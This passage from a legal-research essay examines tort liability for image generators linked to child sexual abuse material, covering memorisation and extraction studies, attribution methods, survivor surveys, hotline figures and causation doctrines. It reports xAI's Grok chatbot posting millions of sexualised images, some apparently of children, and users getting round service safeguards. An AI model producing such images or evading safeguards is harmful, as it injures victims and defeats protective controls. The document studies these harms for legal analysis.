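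Later work shows that models can reproduce more than those 94 pictures. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4 without using captions or the training data. Many were stock photographs, brand watermarks and shop templates that ordinary prompting rarely produces. A defendant therefore can't prove that its model has memorised nothing by showing that a few thousand normal prompts produced no copies. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that newer systems still produced pictures that were largely copies, with one part changed, even after their makers had removed duplicates from the training data.

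### How many pictures of a person a model needs

A model can also learn what someone looks like without copying any single photograph. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many pictures that takes. They counted the training pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, prompted Stable Diffusion with each person's name, and used face-recognition software to compare the results with the training pictures. For people with few training pictures, the similarity was close to zero. In the 1.x models, it rose sharply at about 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. In version 2.1, these thresholds were 369 and 527. Fifteen human judges agreed with the estimated celebrity threshold in 82.5% of cases.

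A known victim would have to appear in about 7% of the 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B to reach even the lowest of these thresholds through abuse images alone. That would be unusual but is possible, since images of some victims circulate very widely and the audit probably missed many abuse images. Ordinary photographs of the same person could add to the count.

The estimate also depends on names. Verma and colleagues prompted for famous people whose names appeared in captions, but a caption on an abuse image may give no name or a false one, so the model would have less to connect a prompt with that person's face. The team also compared different people instead of retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person, so it had to assume that everyone in a group was equally easy to learn and that each picture counted equally. Several exceptions the team found cast doubt on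 these assumptions. One celebrity appeared in 706 training pictures but was alone in only six, and the model imitated her face badly.

### Further training by users

Offenders can add a particular child's likeness to a finished model by training it further, and Creţu and colleagues tested whether filtering the original data would hinder this. They further trained their filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, using a tiny number of pictures compared with the original dataset. The model trained on the larger dataset then needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart to produce a child in glasses, and the model trained on the smaller dataset needed one more. The children still looked two to three years older than those from unfiltered models.

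The team also adapted models to three child actors who became famous after the training data was collected. Filtering made no statistically significant difference to whether raters recognised the children. The comparison used only ten pictures per model for each child and five raters from the research team, so it would probably have caught a large effect but could have missed a modest one.

To simulate perfectly filtered training data, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that did not exist when Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained. No prompt produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed it wearing glasses. The later training was therefore enough to add a concept that the original data could not have contained, and the original model supplied the rest, including the glasses.

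Ó Ciardha and colleagues are more hopeful about filtering. They cite research in which careful selection of training data made language models harder to adapt for harmful purposes, but the experiments on image generators suggest the opposite. Filtering still has some value for a closed service, where users usually cannot retrain the model. Users sometimes get round such a service's safeguards, so a refusal does not show that the model is unable to produce the image.

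Someone who adapts a model may create a further risk by sharing it. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that outsiders can recover training pictures from adapted models posted online. Adapted models are trained on few pictures, which makes memorisation much more likely. If those pictures were CSAM, sharing the model could amount to spreading recoverable copies.

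### Tracing an output back to training images

Data attribution tries to estimate how much particular training examples changed what a model produces. The most direct method is to retrain the model without one example. Let *v*(*D*) be some measure of the model's output after training on dataset *D*, such as the share of attempts that show a child in glasses. The effect of example *i* is

Δᵢ = *v*(*D*) − *v*(*D* without *i*).

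Doing this for every picture in a dataset of billions would mean training billions of models. Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating how the model's weights would have changed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, give the formula, which holds up to a sign and a factor for the size of the dataset:

influence of *i* = *g*ᵥᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

The calculation starts with *g*ᵢ, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on training picture *i*. The matrix *H* describes how the error over the whole dataset curves as the weights change. Multiplying *g*ᵢ by the inverse of *H* gives an estimate of how the final weights would shift if the picture counted slightly more or less. Multiplying that result by *g*ᵥ, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, gives an estimate of how far the output would move.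 Modern models have too many weights for anyone to compute *H* exactly, so researchers use simplified versions of it.

Both methods can miss the effect of a group of images. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pictures of children in glasses, and a model trained on it produces a child in glasses in 40% of attempts. Removing any one picture lowers the rate only to 39.99%, because the model learns nearly the same thing from the other 99, but removing all 100 lowers it to zero. The 100 individual effects of 0.01 percentage points add up to one point, although removing the whole group lowers the rate by 40 points. Adding up influence scores gives the same wrong answer, since each score approximates the effect of removing a single picture.

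Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this better. Imagine adding the pictures to the dataset one at a time in a random order and noting how much each one raises the rate when it arrives. A picture's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For a dataset of *n* pictures,

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other pictures and |*S*| is the number of pictures in it. The values always add up to the total effect. In the example the pictures are interchangeable, so each gets 0.4 points, which is 40 times its effect when removed alone.

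However, a Shapley value does not show what would have happened without the pictures. The dataset might also contain pictures of children without glasses and of adults with glasses, from which the model can learn to depict children with glasses.

| Pictures in the training data | Attempts that show a child in glasses |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 0% |
| The 100 direct pictures only | 40% |
| The substitutes only | 38% |
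| Both groups | 40% |

Removing the direct pictures from the full dataset now lowers the rate by only two points. But if each group counts as one contributor, the direct pictures add 40 points when they are added first and two when they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 21. That gives them more than half the credit for a result that would have been almost the same without them. The Shapley value may be a reasonable way to divide a payment, but it cannot show that the direct pictures were a but-for cause of the output. Tort law's test for harms with more causes than were needed to produce them determines which of the two numbers matters.

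Exact Shapley values also take far too much computation, because 100 pictures have about 10³⁰ possible subsets and each subset needs its own model. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes sampling some of the subsets and fine-tuning a slimmed-down model on each instead of retraining from scratch. It assigns credit to contributors rather than single pictures. In a lawsuit, a contributor could be a website or one victim with many images.

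### How far a court could rely on attribution

The best check on an attribution method is to remove the pictures it ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether the output gets worse. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) did this on small-image datasets, removing 2% and 10% of the data. Its version of influence functions consistently found pictures that mattered more to the output than those found by older methods. The paper also notes that some rival methods need careful tuning, which requires retraining the model many times.

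Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, using a model trained on about 100,000 pictures. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500 training pictures that an attribution method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. With the best method, the model's error on the generated picture rose by 0.0058, and removing the top 4,000 raised it by 0.0107. Removing either 500 or 4,000 random pictures raised it by 0.0035, which suggests that most of that 0.0035 came from retraining itself.

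Attribution can therefore find groups of pictures that affect a model. But 500 pictures were 0.5% of that dataset, about 9,000 times the share of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. The effect of a share as small as LAION-5B's could easily be too small to distinguish from random differences between training runs.

Nobody has checked these methods in the same way on a large commercial generator. Wang and colleagues applied theirs to Stable Diffusion, but retraining it was too expensive, so they measured only whether their fast method agreed with a slower one, which could itself be wrong. The fast method also only ranks pictures by influence, while a court would need to know how much influence each picture had to divide damages.

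Methods also perform very differently from one test to another. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw a red triangle. Of the ten training examples that their new method ranked highest for shape, 92% had the right shape. Three older methods scored between 1% and 37%. D-TRAK, which scored 1%, had been among the better methods in Wang's retraining test. An expert who picked a different method could reach a very different conclusion about the same picture. Even the 92% figure measures only whether the examples had the right shape, not whether the output depended on them.

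Visual resemblance cannot replace retraining as a test of which images influenced an output. *Computational Copyright* (2023) compared similarity scores with the results of retraining music generators and found that similarity did not predict which training pieces had influenced the output. Image generators may differ, but a lawyer should not assume that the training image most like an output influenced it most. A near-exact copy is much stronger evidence of influence, because it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

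Researchers disagree about whether courts should use attribution results. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) argues that attribution can supply forensic evidence in copyright cases, such as when a rights holder's hidden watermark appears in a generated image. The watermark would be good evidence that the trainer used the image, but it would not measure how much the image changed the output. *DataDignity* (2026), which presents an attribution method for language models, warns that a high score is not "a definitive causal claim" and that the method should not be used to assign legal responsibility automatically. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a legal criterion under which a work matters if a model retrained without it could no longer produce the output. Applied to one victim at a time, that criterion would clear a trainer whenever the model could have produced the same output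 using other people's images.

At present, an attribution score could help a claimant decide which records to demand or which pictures an expert should examine, but it could not support a finding that one person's images account for, for example, 3% of an output. A retraining test on the defendant's own data would be far better evidence, but usually only the defendant has the data and computers to run it. Verma and colleagues estimated in 2024 that finding the threshold for a single concept by retraining would cost about $10 million, which a large developer could afford but hardly any victim could. A test with real abuse images would also need a lawful arrangement with the authorities, and a test with substitute images would again leave room to dispute whether the results apply to real ones.

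### What the experiments support for each harm

A victim whose abuse images a company used in training doesn't need these experiments to show harm, because the copying itself is the harm. Memorisation matters to the victim's claim because it could leave copies recoverable from the model after the company deletes its dataset. This is unlikely for most pictures in a very large dataset, but an expert would have to test the particular model to rule it out.

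For new images of a known victim, the evidence points mainly to whoever adapted the model. A general model can usually imitate a face only after training on hundreds of pictures of it, but later training can add a likeness that was never in the original data. The original trainer's data becomes a plausible cause if the model nearly copies a training image or produces the victim's likeness without adaptation. The original trainer may still have supplied the general ability that the offender built on, but a model can have that ability without training on this victim's images.

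When a user makes sexual images of someone who was never in the dataset, the abuse images in it are probably not a but-for cause, because pictures of children and adult sexual content can be enough in combination. Abuse images may still have made the output more likely or more realistic, but nobody has measured by how much. The experiments better support the complaint that the trainer put pictures of children and adult sexual content into the same model and then released its weights. For adult victims, the causal link to nonconsensual images is weaker still, since consensual pornography can teach a model the same things about adult bodies. None of these studies compared consensual and nonconsensual images, so they cannot show whether the nonconsensual ones made any difference.

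## What survivors and hotlines report about the harm

Money damages depend on what a victim has lost as well as on who caused the loss. Much of the evidence about that loss comes from people whose abuse images circulated long before image generators existed. Salter (2025) notes in *The forgotten victims of the internet* that such images can still circulate decades later.

### Living with images that stay online

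Until 2017, researchers had almost no information about the views of CSAM survivors as a group, according to Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025) in *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Survivors’ Survey* (2017) changed that. It was an online survey, offered in four languages, of 150 adults who said someone had recorded their sexual abuse in childhood. Most questions let them answer in their own words. Nearly 70% worried constantly that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. The Centre also concluded that the recordings could hold survivors back in education and at work.

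*Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors*, a 2024 follow-up by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, drew on responses from 281 people, though not all of them answered every question. Of the 135 who said whether they worried about being recognized, 100 did. 82 survivors had already been recognized, and 78 of them then suffered further harassment or abuse, such as stalking or the publication of their private details. At least 28% of the full sample therefore suffered harassment or abuse after being recognized.

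Survivors also do much of the work of getting images removed. Of the 169 who discussed removal, 100 had never asked an online service to take their images down. Some didn't know how, some couldn't face looking at the pictures again, and some expected the company to do nothing. Many who did ask faced delays, got no reply or were refused.

Neither survey used a random sample. The Centre acknowledges that its 2017 respondents were probably more likely than other survivors to be in touch with a support network, and that someone could have answered twice. Ballin and colleagues add that the sample leaned towards Northern and Western Europe. Almost half the respondents described abuse by several offenders working together, so their losses may be greater than those of a typical victim. But people too unwell to fill in a long questionnaire are missing. The percentages therefore can't be applied to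 all victims, of whom NCMEC's database alone listed more than 13,200 by July 2017. This matters less in a lawsuit, because claimants must prove their own losses.

### What survivors have said about AI training

Survivors have said very little in public about the use of their images to train AI. The 2017 survey predates modern image generators. The Phoenix 11, a group of eleven women whose abuse images still circulate, objected in a 2024 statement, *DON’T LEAVE CSAM VICTIMS BEHIND IN LEGISLATIVE EFFORTS*, that internet companies make money from the offenders who share those images. The statement does not mention AI. Another survivor told the Guardian that AI could let offenders invent new scenes of her abuse and make it look as if she had enjoyed it, but this complaint is about what people make with a model rather than the training itself.

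The closest evidence on training comes from research into lawful uses of abuse images, such as police work and the development of detection software. Monash University's *Handle with care* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals, and on 87 anonymous survey responses. In a joint statement, participants said that for many of them even lawful use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". But Ballin and colleagues quote a lawyer who said that several clients would have welcomed police use of their images to catch abusers.

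One survivor's account, openDemocracy's *First I was trafficked, then the internet immortalised it*, suggests that consent does not always remove the harm. The survivor let a child protection organisation put her childhood photographs into a database for finding and removing images of her abuse. She hoped this would help her, but it still felt like a violation. A company that scraped abuse images to build a commercial image generator had neither consent nor a protective purpose, so survivors would probably object at least as strongly. This is an inference, because Ballin and colleagues found no substantial research on what survivors think about how organisations use their images.

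Many survivors may never find out that a company trained on their images. In the United States, victims can ask the authorities to notify them when their images are part of the evidence behind a conviction, but this does not apply when a company simply finds the same images in its training data, because there is no conviction. Researchers at Monash University found that some survivors want to know about uses of their images and others do not, and recommend notification schemes that survivors can choose to join. A legal duty to notify every victim could cause some of the distress that a court would then have to compensate.

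### AI-made images that hotlines find

The evidence is better on what offenders make with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse during 2025. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. They placed 65% of these in Category A, the most severe of three categories in UK sentencing guidelines, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. AI-made material was still a small share of everything they dealt with.

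The rise in the number of videos, about 265-fold, is so large partly because the 2024 figure was so low. The increase is probably real, because the analysts also saw the technology improve. The first fully synthetic videos they found, in early 2024, were jerky and unconvincing, but realistic ones were common by 2025. However, the size of the increase is a poor guide to how many such videos exist. The Foundation's staff search for material as well as taking reports from the public, so their totals depend partly on where they look. They cannot see what people keep offline or share through encrypted networks.

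Hotlines may also undercount AI images as the technology improves. The Foundation's analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata shows that it is, so they may log the most convincing fakes as photographs. Other organisations have only recently begun to count AI images. AlgorithmWatch's *In Small Towns Across France, Victims Face an Uphill Battle for Justice* reports that a French helpline used to group them with other CSAM but had made them a separate category by mid-2026.

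A survey by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL, which the Foundation cites, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That total was presumably scaled up from a sample, and a survey of children measures something different from a count of files. Even so, the gap between 1.2 million children and 8,029 files is too large for hotline figures to serve as an estimate of the number of victims.

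The Foundation has also found many models that offenders adapted to imitate particular children. In December 2025 its analysts examined one dark web forum that offered 202 models. Some imitated identified abuse victims, and others child actors, influencers or young athletes. The Foundation does not say how many were in each group. Swirsky (2025) reports in *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety* that one offender had shared links to models of 128 victims. One survivor, now in her twenties, was abused between the ages of three and eight, and anyone can download a model built from images of that abuse for free.

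Hotline analysts' reports are strong evidence that AI harms known victims, because the analysts have seen the victims' original abuse images. They sometimes recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the child and know the scene never happened. But a model that offenders fine-tuned is not evidence that its original trainer also had the abuse images.

Other children first become victims through an ordinary photograph. About 21% of reports to Report Remove, a British service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down, involve digitally altered pictures, though not all of these involve AI. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study of financial sexual extortion reports. Among the reports with identifiable tactics, 11% involved fabricated sexual images of the child. AlgorithmWatch describes a girl in France who had never shared a sexual picture. A blackmailer sent her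 AI-generated ones and demanded real images in return for keeping the fakes private.

Hotlines can rarely say which model produced an image. In January 2026 an offender posted 16 images on a dark web forum and said they came from Grok Imagine, the image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI. Three were illegal under UK law, but the Foundation could not verify where any of them came from. Metadata sometimes names the software and models an offender used, but it is easy to remove and would not normally show what was in the original trainer's dataset. The survivor who wrote for openDemocracy cannot say when someone first put her image into a deepfake, because so many people have shared it.

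### Three million images in eleven days

The origin of an image is much easier to establish when a chatbot posts it from its own account. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

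The best-known estimate of how many were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It sorted them with the help of AI, and Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* says that manual review confirmed the cases involving apparent minors. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The group classed 12,995 images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, and scaled these up to the total:

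12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

If the sample was random and the sorting correct, the 95% margin of error on the first figure is only about 30,000 either way. The second figure is based on far fewer images, and its range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition creates much more uncertainty than the sampling. The group counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A woman who asked Grok to put her own picture in a bikini would count. The three million figure is therefore not an estimate of nonconsensual intimate images, and some of the 23,300 pictures of children may fall outside the legal definition of CSAM.

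Other researchers used narrower or otherwise different definitions. AI Forensics (2026) collected its own sample, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, and 0.5% sexualised and probably of children |
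| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% with people in minimal clothing, and 2% with people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours of posts in early January | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour |

Conger and colleagues' share works out to about 1.8 million images over nine days. They left out men and children and describe their figure as conservative, so it is the safer one to quote as a minimum. AI Forensics' 2% is much higher than the campaign group's 0.5%, but it includes pictures that were not sexual and pictures of 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. AI Forensics also relied on Google's Gemini model to judge age.

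All four counts leave out what users made privately in Grok's app and on its website. They count pictures rather than people, and one woman might appear in hundreds of pictures, so the counts don't show how many people could sue. But they do connect the images to a particular deployer, which hotline data rarely does. The number of images fell sharply after X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, which suggests that the deployer could have reduced the harm sooner.

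### Losses with a price and losses without

Some of the harm to survivors is financial. They may pay for therapy, lose a job after harassment at work, or hire a lawyer to get images removed. The surveys show that survivors have these losses, but calculating how much each person lost requires their own invoices, pay records and medical assessments.

Bills can also understate the loss. The survivor who wrote for openDemocracy had a lawyer who spent months getting a single video removed and charged her nothing. Ballin and colleagues report a shortage of specialist support for adult survivors, so a survivor's therapy bill may be low only because they could not find a therapist.

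For a known victim, a court must also separate the loss that AI added from her existing loss. Suppose a survivor was spending $6,000 a year on therapy because of the original abuse, and spends $8,000 after learning that offenders are sharing a model of her. The extra $2,000 is the easiest part to claim from those responsible for the model. But if she had been recovering and would soon have needed only $3,000 of therapy a year, the model has cost her $5,000 a year. An expert would have to estimate how she would have recovered without it.

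Fear of being recognized, loss of control and injury to dignity have no market price, but they can change how a person lives. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, the Children's Commissioner for England found that girls were cutting back their presence online to protect themselves from nudify apps. The Foundation also quotes a girl whose classmates made fake nude pictures of her when she was 14. She said they carried "the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo would have". Courts have had to assign monetary values to some of these losses in restitution cases over abuse images that were not AI-generated.

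Training a model on someone's abuse images may cause that person only non-financial harm, especially if they never learn of it. When someone with no history of abuse is targeted with a nudify app, there is no earlier abuse to separate out, so the cost of any therapy or time off work that follows from the fake image is easier to measure and to attribute to the people who made and supplied it.

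## Tort rules for harm with many causes

A victim who can prove a loss must still connect it to a defendant. The but-for test works well when one person does one harmful thing, but it can fail when many people contribute. The wrongful part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury (Keren-Paz and Wright 2018, *Liability for Mass Sexual Abuse*), so much depends on what the defendant did wrong. Suppose a user makes a sexual picture of a classmate. If the trainer's wrong was to release a model without safeguards, the victim may be able to show that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the picture. If the wrong was to train on abuse images, she must show that the model needed those images to produce the picture, and the experiments suggest that it probably did not.

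Courts have relaxed the but-for test in several situations. The leading cases concern shotguns, drugs, sewage and asbestos, so a victim would have to persuade a court that a case about a dataset or a model is similar enough to these.

### Two hunters and one pellet

In 1945, three men were hunting quail in California when two of them fired at a bird in the direction of the third, Charles Summers, who stood in plain view 75 yards away. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell which of the two guns it came from. Under the ordinary rule, Summers would have recovered nothing, because neither man was more likely than not to have fired it.

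In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the two shooters. Each had to pay for the whole injury unless he could show that the pellet was not his. The court reasoned that both had been careless towards Summers, and that both could escape liability if he had to prove whose pellet hit him. This rule, called alternative liability, requires that each defendant acted wrongfully towards the victim and that one of them caused the harm. In practice, everyone who might have caused the harm must also be before the court.

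The rule does not fit the builder, trainer and deployer of a single model, because they all took part and the dispute is about how much each part mattered. It fits competitors better. If a picture came from one of two nudify apps and neither operator kept records, a court could make each operator prove that the picture came from elsewhere. But both hunters fired towards the same man, while an app that nobody used on this victim endangered her only in the sense that it endangered everyone. She would also have to rule out every other app and every open-weight model on a private computer.

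A further difficulty arises when either of two dataset builders could have caused the harm but only one acted wrongfully. If one scanned its images carefully before publishing them and the other did not, the court has no reason to make the careful one prove its innocence.

### Two hundred makers of one drug

Drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages until US regulators stopped them in 1971. Some daughters of women who had taken it developed cancer at least ten or twelve years after exposure. One daughter, Judith Sindell, could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had produced the drug, and her appeal involved only five of them.

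Alternative liability could not help her, since the maker of the pills might not be among the five. A majority of the Supreme Court of California therefore created market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A victim must sue companies that together made a substantial share of the drug. Each then pays the percentage of her damages that matches its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell's birth. In another DES case in 1988, the court confirmed that each company owes only its own share. A victim who sues companies with 90% of the market can therefore collect at most 90% of her loss.

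Three judges dissented in 1980. Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay even though it was much more likely than not to have played no part in the injury. The majority answered that each company's payments would roughly match the harm its own pills did. For example, if 1,000 daughters each lost $100,000, a company that made 10% of the drug would pay each of them $10,000. Its total of $10 million would equal the cost of the 100 injuries that its own pills probably caused.

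This answer works only if the products are interchangeable. Every company made DES to the same formula, so one company's pills were as dangerous as another's. Training datasets differ far more, and abuse images made up a much larger share of NudeNet than of LAION-5B. Models and apps differ too, because some developers filter their data and block prompts while others advertise that their products can undress people. If a court divided damages by number of users, a careful company would pay for harm caused by its careless competitors.

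Market-share liability might fit nudify apps that all run the same open-weight model without a filter. Their products would be nearly interchangeable, and each operator would have acted wrongfully. But the victim would need to find operators with a substantial share of the market, and someone would have to measure the shares of anonymous businesses and free downloads.

### Small contributions that add up

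The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, gives the example of three people who lean on a car at the same time, causing it to roll off a cliff. Each pushed too weakly to move the car alone, but any two of them would have been enough. The car would still have fallen if any one person had been absent, so nobody is a but-for cause. The Restatement treats all three as causes. Courts and lawyers often call this aggregate causation.

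The principle has two versions. The first treats a group's conduct as a whole. If the group's combined acts were a but-for cause of the harm, and the ordinary test would excuse every member, then each member counts as a cause. Keren-Paz and Wright criticise this version because it also counts people who contributed nothing. If a passer-by who whistled while the others pushed were added to the group, the four together would still be a but-for cause of the fall.

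They prefer to ask whether an act was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions, or NESS. Two of the pushers, the slope and the missing guard rail are together enough to move the car, and each of the two pushers is necessary to that set. The whistler is not necessary to any such set. Likewise, a company that trained on LAION-5B is not a cause of a picture that a user made with another company's model, even if a claimant treats everyone who used the dataset as one group.

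Courts reached similar results long before anyone stated the test. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, 26 factories discharged waste into a stream. No factory's waste would have done harm alone, but the combined waste produced a stench that made the plaintiff's property useless, and the court held all the factories responsible. The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Brief for the United States* (2014) cites other pollution cases and later asbestos cases that reached the same result. ALI's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) reports that the US Supreme Court drew on the principle in a 2014 restitution case about possession of abuse images.

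Aggregate causation could make experimental results more useful to a victim suing a trainer. In the earlier example of children in glasses, removing the direct pictures lowered the success rate by only two points because the model could learn from substitutes. Under a strict but-for test, that two-point drop would decide whether the direct pictures were a cause. Under the NESS test, a court could also consider that the direct pictures would have produced the full 40% rate without the substitutes. Abuse images might therefore count as a cause of an output even though lawful pictures would nearly have been enough to produce it. The victim would still need evidence that the abuse images contributed in this way, and nobody has published such evidence for a large model.

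US courts generally excuse trivial contributions to harm that had more causes than were needed to produce it, so a trainer could argue that a few thousand pictures among billions are too trivial to count. Keren-Paz and Wright would excuse a contribution only if it is small compared with the other individual contributions, rather than with the total. On their approach, one victim's photograph is not trivial, because it has about as much influence as any other photograph. Every holiday picture in the dataset would also be a cause, but the people who posted those pictures would owe nothing because they did nothing wrong.

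The rule fits better when many people target one victim. Suppose hundreds of users on several services make fake sexual pictures of the same woman, and she becomes too distressed to work. No single picture was necessary for that result, but each user acted wrongfully and contributed to it. Keren-Paz and Wright argue that the distress caused by widely shared abuse images is indivisible, because a person has one emotional state at any moment, not a separate portion for each offender. The Department of Justice argued instead in its brief that courts can apportion similar losses. Some injuries are separate on either view. Each trainer that copies a survivor's abuse image commits a new violation of her privacy, which no other trainer caused.

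After finding that someone was a cause of harm, a court must still decide how much they owe. The Department of Justice pointed out that many courts that accepted aggregate causation still divided the damages. But in *Northup v. Eakes* (1918), where oil that several companies had let into a river caught fire and damaged an Oklahoma man's property, the court held each company liable for the entire loss.

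### Raising the risk of harm

English courts have gone further and sometimes hold a defendant liable for raising the risk of an injury, without proof that it contributed to the injury at all. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips traces this approach to the case of a man who worked in hot brick kilns and cycled home covered in dust because his employer had wrongly failed to provide showers. He developed dermatitis. Nobody could say whether a shower would have prevented it, but in 1972 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed his claim because cycling home unwashed had added to the risk.

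In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords applied the same idea to mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had wrongly exposed each worker to asbestos, and scientists could not show whose dust had started the disease. The judges let the workers sue any of those employers. Lord Bingham warned that otherwise an employer could escape liability by hiring only people whom others had already exposed. A trainer would have a similar advantage if it could add abuse images to a dataset and avoid liability because the data was already harmful.

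The exception applies only if the other possible cause worked in the same way as the defendant's, as Lord Hoffmann explained in the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). He used this rule to distinguish a 1988 case in which the House of Lords had rejected a claim for a premature baby who went blind after a doctor negligently gave him too much oxygen. Four other conditions could also have blinded the baby, and nothing showed that oxygen was to blame. The other cause need not have been wrongful, and Mr Barker had exposed himself to some of the asbestos while working as a self-employed plasterer.

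The judges in *Barker* also decided, by four to one, to limit each employer's liability to its share of the risk, according to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*. Lord Hoffmann compared risk to raffle tickets. Someone who buys a whole book has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one ticket, and a court can divide the chance of causing an indivisible disease in the same way. Parliament reversed this limit for mesothelioma later in 2006, so any employer that materially increased the risk is now liable for the whole loss. According to Law Gazette's *Negligence*, a court has acknowledged that this has "draconian consequences" for an employer responsible for little of the exposure.

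Training data meets some of these conditions surprisingly well. Lawful and unlawful pictures change a model's weights by the same process, much as innocent and wrongful dust may cause the same cancer. Suppose abuse images raised a model's chance of producing a harmful picture from 15% to 20%. The chance that they were responsible for a particular picture is then

(20% − 15%) ÷ 20% = 25%.

That falls short of the ordinary standard, which requires more than 50%, so the images would have to more than double the risk. But under *Barker*, the trainer would owe 25% of the loss, and under the mesothelioma rule, all of it.

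An English court would probably refuse to extend the exception this far. Lord Rodger, one of the judges in *Fairchild*, thought it should apply only where proof is inherently impossible. Retraining a model without the abuse images could in principle supply the proof, although few victims could pay for it. Lord Hoffmann also stressed that the employers owed a duty meant to protect workers from the disease in that case, and courts have not established a comparable duty for people who train models. The exception would be an even worse fit for a deployer that failed to block prompts, because weak safeguards and harmful training data contribute to harm in different ways.

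### Joining in or helping

People who commit a wrong together, such as two drivers racing on a public road, are each liable for all of the resulting harm, even if only one of them directly caused the injury. The Restatement (Second) of Torts extends this liability to someone who knows that another person's conduct is wrongful and gives substantial help or encouragement. It also covers someone who substantially helps another person bring about a wrongful result and whose own conduct also breaches a duty to the victim. Lawyers call all three situations concerted action.

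Sindell argued that the DES makers had acted in concert, since they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The Supreme Court of California rejected this because companies in every industry imitate one another, and she had not alleged even a tacit agreement to skip tests or omit warnings. AI companies that all scraped the web without checking for abuse images could make the same defence.

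She also relied on a case about blasting caps that had injured 13 children. The six manufacturers made up virtually the whole US industry and had left some safety work to their trade association, so a federal court was willing to treat them as jointly in control of the risk. The California judges would not extend that reasoning to 200 drug companies in a heavily regulated industry. A handful of AI developers that delegated their data checks to a shared body would resemble the blasting-cap makers more than the drug companies.

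Cooperation is easier to prove within a single supply chain, but knowledge is still hard to prove. Stability AI gave LAION real help by funding it, but to hold the company liable for knowingly assisting a wrong, a victim would need to show that it knew LAION was acting wrongfully. General awareness that scraped data can contain bad material is weaker evidence of this than a warning about particular images. A victim has a much stronger case against the operator of a nudify app, which knowingly supplies the means and could plausibly be held liable together with the user. The same applies to someone who shares a model adapted to imitate a known victim.

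### When a user's crime cuts off liability

A builder, trainer or deployer that helped cause a harm may escape liability because someone else committed a crime afterwards. Lawyers call a later act that relieves an earlier party of liability a *superseding cause*. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a railway's derailed tank car leaked petrol into a street, and a man threw down a match. The court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to cause it.

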